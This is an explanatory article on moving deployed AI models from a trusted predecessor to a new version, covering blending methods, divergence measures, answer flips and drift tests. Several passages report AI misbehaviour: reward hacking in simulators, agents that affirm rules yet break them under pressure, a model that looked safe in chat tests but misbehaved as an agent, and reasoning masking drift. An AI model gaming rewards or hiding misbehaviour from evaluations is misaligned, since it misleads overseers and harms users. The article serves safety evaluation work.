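# Interpolating between trusted and new policies when updating deployed models

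## What it means to move gradually from a trusted model to a new one

A developer can replace a deployed AI model all at once or gradually. A gradual change keeps the system's behaviour close, for a while, to that of a version the developer already knows. The model in service is the trusted predecessor, and its proposed replacement is the candidate. Interpolation, or blending, is any procedure that produces behaviour between the two. The mixing weight, α, is the candidate's share of the blend, from 0 (all predecessor) to 1 (all candidate).

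The case for caution is that tests miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o four days after its rollout started, because the model had become sycophantic in ways that the mostly good test results had not shown.

### Policies and trajectories

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn any text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's policy is the probability distribution over the next token given the text so far.

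An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act by issuing tool calls as well as write text. These calls can search the web, run code or place an order, and the model receives the results as further input. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a map from the whole history of the interaction to a probability distribution over actions.

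What counts as one action is partly a matter of choice. Much work on training treats every token as a separate action, whereas *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) assigns probabilities to actions in the environment. A shopping agent that asks "Shall I order it?" takes the same action as one that asks "Do you want me to go ahead?", so two models may differ a good deal in wording and hardly at all in behavior. But changing one token in a tool call can also determine whether money leaves an account.

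A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, outputs and tool calls in one run. The policy and the environment produce it together, and an early choice affects what the agent sees later. For example, an agent that skips one question to its user may three steps later reach a payment page that its predecessor would never have opened. A policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation, is therefore different from how it acts in those situations.

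### What an update changes

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and the agent's policy depends on both. A developer can therefore change the policy by changing the scaffold, without updating the model's weights.

Anthropic did this by accident with its programming agent Claude Code. Users complained for six weeks in the spring of 2026 while the model's weights stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. In April it added an instruction to the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation, asking for less verbose answers. Code quality suffered, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days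 later. Anthropic wrote that each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the result looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

Tools matter in the same way. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced an old keyword search with newer search models. On a set of 648 finance questions, one of these models raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 306 to 462, but 28 of the original 306 no longer had one. There is some disagreement about how to classify such a change. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts tools as part of the environment, not the agent. On that view, a new search tool changes the trajectories but not the policy, though users asking those 28 questions get worse search results either way.

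Memory is easier to overlook, because the new model usually inherits it. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, write notes on the same 48 invented histories and then answer questions from them. Qwen got 47.2% right from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Most of the problem came from what the notes left out. In a calibration run, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions needed, and Llama's kept 64.5%. When both models filled in records with the same fixed fields, swapping the writer made almost no difference. Upgrading between versions of one model may do less damage than switching families, but the new model's score with a fresh memory doesn't show how large the effect of inherited memory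 will be, or even whether it will help or hurt.

So the candidate is best understood as the whole configuration that will run. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems, also treats the system's policy as the thing to evaluate, including when it searches, remembers, checks an answer or declines to give one. A developer who compares two sets of weights with identical prompts and empty memories has not tested what users will get.

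### What makes a predecessor trusted

A developer learns about its current model from testing before release and from use since then, which includes requests that no tester thought of. "Trusted" means that the model has this record, not that anyone has proved it safe. A trusted model can still have known faults, as well as rare ones that have never shown up. If an agent has completed 10,000 independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, since at that rate a clean record of this length would occur about one time in twenty.

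The trusted model's record also comes from a particular system in a particular use. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a work on engineered systems in general, warns that data from an old system often represent a new one poorly, because the design, usage and surroundings have changed. Uncertainty about the effect of the change often outweighs the information in the old data. Engineers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points to methods that use safe operation before a software change as evidence of safety after it, but these methods need added assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, which limits the early risk while evidence from safe operation accumulates.

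A mixture of the trusted predecessor and the candidate is a new policy with no record of its own. Its closeness to the predecessor is a reason to rely on the predecessor's record, but how good a reason depends on in what respects the two are close.

### Better on average, worse for some

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can rise even when the new model gets some questions wrong that the old model got right. Each such case is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips between successive versions of small open-weight models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 3.1 points, but Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

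On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the new model scored 2.1 points higher but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly. Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to answer without any working and the losses were concentrated among questions on which the old model had been unsure. The GSM8K figure is less affected by guessing.

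Losses can also cluster by subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times to separate real change from chance. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall but lost ground in physics, where about three questions got reliably worse for every two that got reliably better. A physicist could therefore find the upgrade worse while an economist finds it better. Qwen3 beat Qwen2.5 by 2.8 points but lost ground in law. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because the total number of worsened questions was within the range Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels. All these models are small, and the two studies don't show how often the largest models flip.

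People rely on more than correct answers. In a small manual trial of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one returned JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change may break a program that reads the output, even if the content is good. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) also count a change from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer against an update, because users learn how a model fails and work around it. Someone who knows that an assistant garbles dates will check the dates, but won't know to check currencies if an update fixes the dates and starts garbling currencies.

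Staying with the trusted model is not necessarily safer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one of its prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a regression of 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Users who have got used to the better version can therefore be worse off if it is withdrawn.

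### Putting a number on the difference

Suppose an old shopping agent asks its user for confirmation before 90% of purchases, and its candidate replacement asks before 50%. Two standard measures express this difference as a distance.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The only two outcomes are asking and not asking, and the probability of each differs by 0.4 between the two agents. The total variation distance is therefore 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This means no event that depends only on this one decision can become more than 40 percentage points more likely under the new agent.

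KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average log-ratio. Take outcomes drawn from one policy, divide the probability that policy gives each outcome by the probability the other policy gives it, take logarithms and average:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

If P is the new agent and Q is the old one, half the draws from P are "ask", with log-ratio ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59, and half are "don't ask", with log-ratio ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. The average, KL(new‖old), is about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives a different value, KL(old‖new) ≈ 0.37 nats.

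KL divergence rises sharply when the new policy often does things the old policy seldom did. Most of the 0.51 comes from the fivefold increase in unconfirmed purchases. If the old agent had always asked, KL(new‖old) would be infinite, while total variation would be only 0.5. Neither number shows which direction of change is dangerous. If the old agent had asked half the time and the new one nine times in ten, total variation would again be 0.4, though most people would call that change harmless, if annoying.

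### Five things to interpolate

A developer can apply the idea at five points between training and full release.

| What the developer interpolates | How the old model comes in | Who meets changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | A penalty or limit holds the candidate near the old policy while it learns | Everyone, once the developer releases the result |
| Weights | The developer averages the two sets of numbers, with share α from the candidate | Everyone, through one merged model |
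| Run-time choice of output | Both models stay available, and a rule combines or chooses between them at each step | Everyone, a little at a time |
| Evidence (shadow testing) | The candidate runs on copies of real requests while the old model gives the answers | Nobody |
| Users | The old model keeps serving a share 1 − α of users | The share α who get the candidate |

Unlike the other four methods, shadow testing does not blend the trusted and new models in any way a user could notice. Its results help developers decide whether to tighten the training limit, what α to choose, and whether to proceed at all.

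The same α means different things in different rows. Take the two shopping agents again, with α = 0.1. If the developer splits the users, nine in ten keep an agent that asks before 90% of purchases, and one in ten gets an agent that asks half the time. If the developer instead mixes each decision, taking it from the old policy with probability 0.9 and from the new one with probability 0.1, everyone has an agent that asks 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time. Averaged over all users, the split also comes to 86%. A monitor that pools all purchases and counts confirmations cannot tell the two arrangements apart. (Averaging the weights offers no such sum. The merged network will ask at some rate, and the developer has to measure it.)

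The two arrangements distribute unconfirmed purchases differently across users. If every user makes ten purchases and each decision is independent, about 6% of users under the split have five or more unconfirmed purchases, compared with fewer than 1% under mixing. Nearly all of these users under the split are in the group with the new agent. However, about 78% of users have at least one unconfirmed purchase under mixing, compared with 69% under the split.

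Abbas and colleagues hold that a limit on failures should apply within each affected group, not just on average. For example, a rule that no user's agent may skip the question before more than one in five purchases would allow the mixed agent but not the split. A rule that at most a tenth of users may be exposed to the candidate would do the opposite.

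## How to measure the distance between two agents' behaviour

Developers who train chat models usually keep them close to an earlier model by penalising KL divergence, because they can compute it from the probabilities that the two models give each token. For a whole reply, they usually use the average token-level KL, which is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over every position in the text. For agents, this average can rank two changes in the wrong order.

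### A harmless change that scores higher than a dangerous one

Suppose the trusted predecessor begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Of course", while the candidate begins 75% with "Sure" and 25% with "Of course". Then

KL(new‖old) = 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13 nats

Few users would notice. Now suppose the predecessor deletes a customer's database in 0.01% of its runs and the candidate does so in 1%:

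KL(new‖old) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

The change in wording scores more than three times as high under KL(new‖old) as the change in database deletions, although in 10,000 runs the candidate deletes about 100 databases and the predecessor deletes one. The gap is wider under KL(old‖new), which gives 0.14 for wording and 0.009 for deletions, and under total variation distance, which gives 0.25 and 0.01.

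KL can understate a large change in a rare behaviour because it averages over what the new policy does. If a behaviour becomes a hundred times more likely, its log-ratio is large (ln 100 ≈ 4.6), but only 1% of the new policy's runs contribute it.

Averaging over tokens dilutes the dangerous change further. If the decision to delete is one token in a run of 500, it adds about 0.00007 nats to the average. Fifty changes of wording like the one above add 0.013 nats, about 180 times as much. A developer who limits KL to 0.13 nats on a single decision, just enough to permit the extra "Sure", would also permit the deletion rate to rise from 0.01% to about 2.8%.

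One advantage of KL divergence is that it is exactly zero when the model is unchanged, which isn't true of measures that rely on sampled behaviour.

### Where small differences in action lead

Token-level KL compares how two policies act in a given situation. Their occupancy measures also reflect which situations they bring about, and for an agent that is often where the harm lies. For a situation s and an action a, the definition is

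μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

t counts the steps of a run, and 1{…} equals 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at that step and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ add up to 1. E is the average over many runs. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, a policy's average reward is Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward for any choice of R.

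Policies that act almost alike can have very different occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose. One policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the trusted one. Their doses are similar, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

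That work is about reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the training score but badly at the goal that score is meant to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which corresponds to the trusted predecessor here. A training score counts as a proxy for the true reward if the two correlate positively over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

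The first half of the definition excludes scores that were never related to the goal, since nobody would be surprised if training on those went badly. The second half sets a natural threshold, because below it the designer would have done better to keep the old policy.

### Five environments with a flawed score

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a policy steers a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The trained policy blocked the on-ramps, so cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the insulin simulator, the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin than on the patient's health.

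The fourth environment is a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chat model using a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. A small preference model served as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward.

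In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without any limit left the true reward below where it started. Laidlaw and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They measured this movement in either the action distribution or occupancy, using either KL or chi-squared (χ²) divergence. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

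| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | (same as on actions) | 16.94 |

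Penalising changes in action prevented the worst outcomes everywhere, but in the pandemic and insulin simulators it produced no real improvement on the base policy. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy out of bad situations also kept it from learning anything useful. Penalising changes in occupancy allowed a large improvement with insulin, close to the −43.4 that the same training reached with the true reward. In traffic the advantage was small. Choosing the best strength for each penalty required the true reward, which a developer cannot see in practice. But occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer without the true reward would probably still do better with them.

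### Why chi-squared divergence often did better

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

This is the same as averaging P(x)/Q(x) − 1 over outcomes drawn from P. In the earlier example, the hundredfold rise in deletions now counts as 99 instead of 4.6. The deletions score 0.98 and the change of wording scores 0.25, so the deletions rank higher, as they should.

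But χ² weights a change by how rare the behaviour was in the predecessor, not by how harmful it is. A harmless phrase that went from 0.01% of replies to 1% would score the same 0.98. If the predecessor had deleted databases in 5% of runs and the candidate did so in 10%, the score would be about 0.05, well below the score for the harmless phrase. The estimate also depends heavily on the predecessor's rates for very rare events. If its true deletion rate is 0.01%, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded runs contain no deletions, and then a single deletion by the candidate makes the estimated χ² infinite.

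Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL on the occupancy of situations and actions together in four environments, and χ² did better in all four. For the chat model, the gap (16.94 against 16.81) is small compared with the variation between training runs. In the pandemic simulator, however, the best result of all (−10.24) came from KL on the occupancy of situations alone.

There is also a theoretical argument for χ². Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

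G ≥ (1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² compares the occupancy measures. To prove this, put both rewards on a standard scale and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, what remains has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then says that its average under the new policy can be at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. The most the proxy can improve at that distance is 0.5, which guarantees a true gain of 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no measure based on action distributions can support a guarantee of this kind.

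The bound has two drawbacks for a developer updating an agent. The developer has to know r, which requires knowing something about the true reward. Also, if the new policy ever does something the base policy never did, such as using a new tool, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

It is also less clear how to apply occupancy measures to language models. When a chat model writes a single reply, there are no later situations to compare, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and the RLHF experiment could not show a difference between them. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to diverge once developers trained agents over many turns or with tools, but they tested no such agent in their five environments. An agent's situation is everything it has read and written so far, and two runs almost never match word for word. Estimating occupancy therefore requires deciding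 which histories count as the same situation, such as all those where a payment page is open and the user hasn't confirmed. Laidlaw and colleagues used a second neural network for this, which they trained to distinguish one policy's situations and actions from the other's.

### Counting changed outcomes

A simpler approach is to run both agents on the same requests and compare what happened. Abbas and colleagues propose a disagreement rate between consecutive versions of a system:

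D = probability that version t and version t + 1 reach different outcomes on the same request

Outcomes here are broad types, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D stays at zero when a reply is only reworded and rises with each new deletion, as it should. Changing an answer's content also leaves D at zero, so Abbas and colleagues want the rate paired with a check of correctness. They also stress that disagreement isn't necessarily bad, since an update may fix something. They offer the rate as a way to find requests worth inspecting, but have not tested it on a real system.

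Disagreement is hard to interpret when agents act at random. In the shopping example, the old agent asks for confirmation before 90% of purchases and the new one before 50%, so they disagree on the same purchase half the time. But two runs of the new agent also disagree half the time, and two runs of the old agent disagree 18% of the time. This disagreement between runs of the same agent is the noise floor, and without knowing it, we can't tell whether a D of 50% means a large change or none. Comparing how often each agent asks avoids the problem.

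The negative flip rate counts only changes for the worse. Echterhoff and colleagues sort every case into one of four groups according to whether the old and new models were right. They compared Llama 1 with Llama 2, each fine-tuned for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy barely changed (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all cases went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. In their comparisons, flips were most common where average accuracy changed least.

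Published flip rates aren't always comparable. Echterhoff and colleagues divide by all cases, while Sheng and Lu divide only by the cases the old model got right. The HellaSwag figure would be about 14% by Sheng and Lu's method. Their largest rate was for an update of Mistral, a small open-weight model, from version 0.2 to 0.3. The new version failed 248 of the 449 competition mathematics problems that the old one had solved, although accuracy on the full set rose by 1.8 points.

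For tasks without a single right answer, Echterhoff and colleagues count a flip whenever a quality score drops. On a set of dialogue summaries, the average score rose from 32.1 with Llama 1 to 32.3 with Llama 2, but 49% of the individual scores fell. We would expect about that percentage if tiny increases and decreases were equally likely, which is a good reason to also report the size of the drops, as Echterhoff and colleagues do.

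*MUSCLE* also tries to reduce flips through training. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the new model. Where those weights already lead to the correct next token, training pulls the output towards the new model's, and elsewhere towards the old model's. On HellaSwag, the flip rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Part of the fall follows from the higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to make new ones. The method did little when the old model was weak. With an old model that solved only 3.4% of school mathematics problems, it reduced the flip rate by 0.04 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

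### Predicting which answers will get worse

Developers need the right answers to count flips, but they usually don't have them once a model is in service. Sheng and Lu asked whether the models' probabilities and internal states could show which answers had probably flipped. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and treated the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

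Some of their signals need only one model. The main one is confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Other signals compare the two versions. These include the average token-level KL divergence, the difference in the probability each model assigns to the same text, and the distance between the models' internal states.

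Many signals might only duplicate the information in the new model's confidence, so Sheng and Lu devised a test of what each signal adds. They fitted a statistical model to predict flips from confidence alone, then added one other signal and checked whether the predictions improved on held-out cases. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen case that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

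On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and adding other single-model signals rarely helped. Adding the KL divergence between the two models' answer probabilities seemed to help a great deal, but for a trivial reason. When the old model was right, any change of answer is a flip, so measuring whether the answer changed is almost the same as measuring whether a flip occurred.

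Token-level KL was more informative for longer answers, though not reliably so. On the harder mathematics set it raised the score by 0.06 to 0.09 for three of the five updates and did almost nothing for the other two. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its effect ranged from −0.08 to +0.23, but each update there had only 10 to 17 flips to predict. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. A threshold on token-level KL that worked for the last update may therefore fail for the next. (Researchers also disagree about whether KL predicts how much a model forgets in training.)

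The task was harder without any answer key. On MMLU-Pro, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the low-confidence questions now included many that the old model had also got wrong. The scores for some signals that compare versions fell less. One such signal is the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the new model's answers, and its score fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for one update on HumanEval.

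Sheng and Lu then tried using the signals to choose between models. They sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model and let the new one answer the rest.

| Update and test | Flips repaired using a cross-version signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
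| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Sending requests back to the old model repairs flips but also loses answers that only the new model gets right, and in the first two rows these losses cancelled or outweighed the gains. The one clear gain is small in absolute terms, with five of 17 flips repaired and a net gain of three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also picked the signal after seeing how the signals performed, and they present the result as a proof of concept. In deployment, such a signal would require running text through both models for every request, which is a lot of computation for sending back only 10% of them.

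### What agents say and what they do

All of those tests score answers, but an agent can correctly say what it ought to do and then do something else. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* by keeping an agent's memory and rules fixed and swapping the underlying model.

Their agent was a workplace assistant with four standing principles, such as following policy even when it is inconvenient, and a short memory of three occasions on which it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They used three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In each run, they first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario from one of 12 regulated domains, and it had to choose an option. A follow-up message challenged its decision, and the agent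 chose again. A separate model judged the replies.

The 96 test items combined the domains with four kinds of pressure, from none to an argument that the rule didn't apply, and two versions of the instructions. Kang and colleagues ran every item five times on each model under four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. In the first condition, the agent had its usual principles and memory. In the second, they reloaded the same agent in a fresh session to measure the noise floor. In the third, they left out the principles and memory, and in the fourth, they added a note saying that the agent's model had changed but its values had not.

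Every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, but after the challenge Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Reloading the same agent changed these rates by less than one percentage point. Swapping GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, which is within the noise.

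The interval for the second difference only just excludes zero, and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for running many comparisons, so the evidence for that difference is weak. The finding of no drift between GLM and DeepSeek is also limited, because its interval reaches 3.5 points, which is larger than either difference they counted as drift. And because they compared average rates, two models that break different rules equally often would look identical.

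The result about agents' statements is firmer. A developer who only asked the agents about their principles would have found no difference between models that broke the rules at rates ranging from 3% to 6% of runs. One reason is that the question was so general that every model scored nearly full marks. A more specific question might have revealed differences.

The same principles and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on GLM or DeepSeek. Without them, Gemma complied 91.2% of the time, less often than GLM with them, so the ranking of the models depended on the text loaded with each model. The note about the agent's unchanged values made no significant difference to any model.

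These were deliberate swaps between model families, and successive versions of one model may differ less. The agents also only picked from a list of options, without carrying them out. Choosing an option is closer to acting than stating a principle is, but an agent might still choose the compliant option on a form and make a different tool call.

### The smallest change a test can find

A test that finds no difference between two agents means little unless we know how small a difference it could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked this out for a set of questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines opportunities to gain more access or resources than its task needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. The set had 30 questions on each of the first two tendencies,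 in six wordings, and 35 on the third, in one wording.

Kaplan had two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer every question twice in each configuration. The true difference between two such samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about resources, the differences across 40 configurations averaged 0.6 percentage points, but a typical one was about 3 points in either direction. A drift of 3 points reported from a single pair of samples could therefore easily be noise. Changing the server could also move the results by up to 3 points.

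Kaplan used this variation to compute the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The lowest figure was about 3 points, for Qwen on resources, when it reasoned before answering and nearly always gave the desired answer. Answers varied more with reasoning off and for Llama, and the figure there was 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, since scoring errors accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the comparisons that Kaplan broke down by source.

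Measuring the low rates that matter most for safety takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that a developer needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. By the same arithmetic, about 800 runs of each agent would usually be enough to detect a rise in the rate of database deletions from 0.01% to 1%, but detecting a rise to 0.1% would take about 11,000. Repeated answers to a handful of questions don't count as independent, so asking eight questions 500 times each is not enough.

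To check that the test could detect a known change, Kaplan trained the models on medical advice that included some subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the desired answer on resources 1.2 points less often than one trained on only correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, its rate was 30 points lower. The share of its answers to new medical questions that were harmful rose from 2% to 42%. At 75% harmful advice, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift on resources. The drift became visible with reasoning on only when 90% of the training answers were harmful.

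This matters for updates because developers change how much a model reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. A candidate that matches its predecessor at one reasoning setting may differ a good deal at another, so a developer should test at every setting that users will get, including the lowest.

Averaging over many tendencies can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, again within the noise, while the score on resources fell by about 18. In the later test with fresh questions, the score on resources fell by 12 points. Effects often shrink in this way when the researcher selected them for being large.

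Kaplan's models were small, and the test used chat questions about what a model would do. Kaplan acknowledges that this leaves a gap, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misbehaving model further safety training on chat prompts. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

### What a usable measure needs

A measure of distance between agents should score their actions, give more weight to worse outcomes and cover situations that only the new agent creates. Evaluators should compare the result with the noise floor and report rare, severe events separately. The table shows how the measures above compare on these requirements.

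| Measure | Scores actions | Weights severity | Covers situations the new agent creates | Compared with the noise floor | Reports rare events separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token-level KL | No, all tokens alike | No | Only on text the new agent wrote | Floor is zero | No |
| χ² on occupancy | Yes | No, it weights rarity | Yes | Developer must add this | No |
| Disagreement rate | Yes, by type of outcome | No | Not on a fixed set of requests | Developer must add this | No |
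| Negative flip rate | Only if the test grades actions | No | Not on a fixed set of questions | Only with repeated runs | No |
| Kang and colleagues' test | Choices, not tool calls | No | Only the reply to a challenge | Yes | No |
| Kaplan's test | No, chat replies | No | No | Yes | No |

The third requirement rules out relying on a fixed list of questions. If the candidate opens payment pages that its predecessor never reached, records of the predecessor's work can't be used to test what the candidate does there. The developer has to run the candidate, in a simulation or under supervision, and score its behaviour in the situations it reaches.

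None of these measures weights failures by severity. To do so, Abbas and colleagues suggest separating failures that can be assigned a defensible price from those that can't. Mistaken refunds can be priced. If wrongful refunds of $40 go from 1% of runs to 2%, the expected loss rises by 40 cents a run, which a developer can weigh against the candidate's benefits. The price should cover harm to users and third parties as well as to the company, and Abbas and colleagues argue that the company shouldn't set it alone because it benefits from a low figure.

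There is no agreed way to value the harm from failures such as disclosing sensitive personal data, and Abbas and colleagues would set a separate maximum probability for each. Improvements elsewhere could not make up for exceeding it. If the limit for deleting a database is 1 in 10,000 runs, a candidate that deletes one in 1% of runs fails, even if the rest of its behaviour has barely changed.

These separate figures need an upper limit as well as a count because, as with the predecessor, a clean record doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A candidate that deletes nothing in 1,000 independent runs could still have a deletion rate of 0.3%, thirty times its predecessor's.

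## Limiting how far training can move the model

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the results of a model's actions with a reward and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Without a limit, it will change any behaviour if the change raises the score, including behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Methods for limiting the change date back more than twenty years, and an early one had a proof that the new policy would do better than the old one.

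### A mixture with a guaranteed gain

That method is conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proposed in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. At every step of a run, the new policy takes the candidate's action with probability α and the predecessor's action otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

gain in average reward ≥ αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²εγ/(1 − γ)²

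The discount γ sets how many steps matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. A is the average improvement when the candidate, instead of the predecessor, chooses one action in a situation the predecessor reaches, and the predecessor carries on afterwards. ε is the largest average improvement or loss in any one situation, where the average is over the candidate's actions. These improvements and losses are on the scale of the discounted average reward.

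The first term is the gain if the candidate acted only in situations that the predecessor had created. But once the candidate has acted, its next action may come in a situation that the predecessor would not have reached. A contains no information about such situations, and the loss there could be as large as ε. The second term grows with α² because this can only happen when the candidate acts at least twice in the same run.

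For small α the gain wins, and for large α the possible loss does. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best value:

α = A(1 − γ)/(4εγ), with a guaranteed gain of A²/(8εγ)

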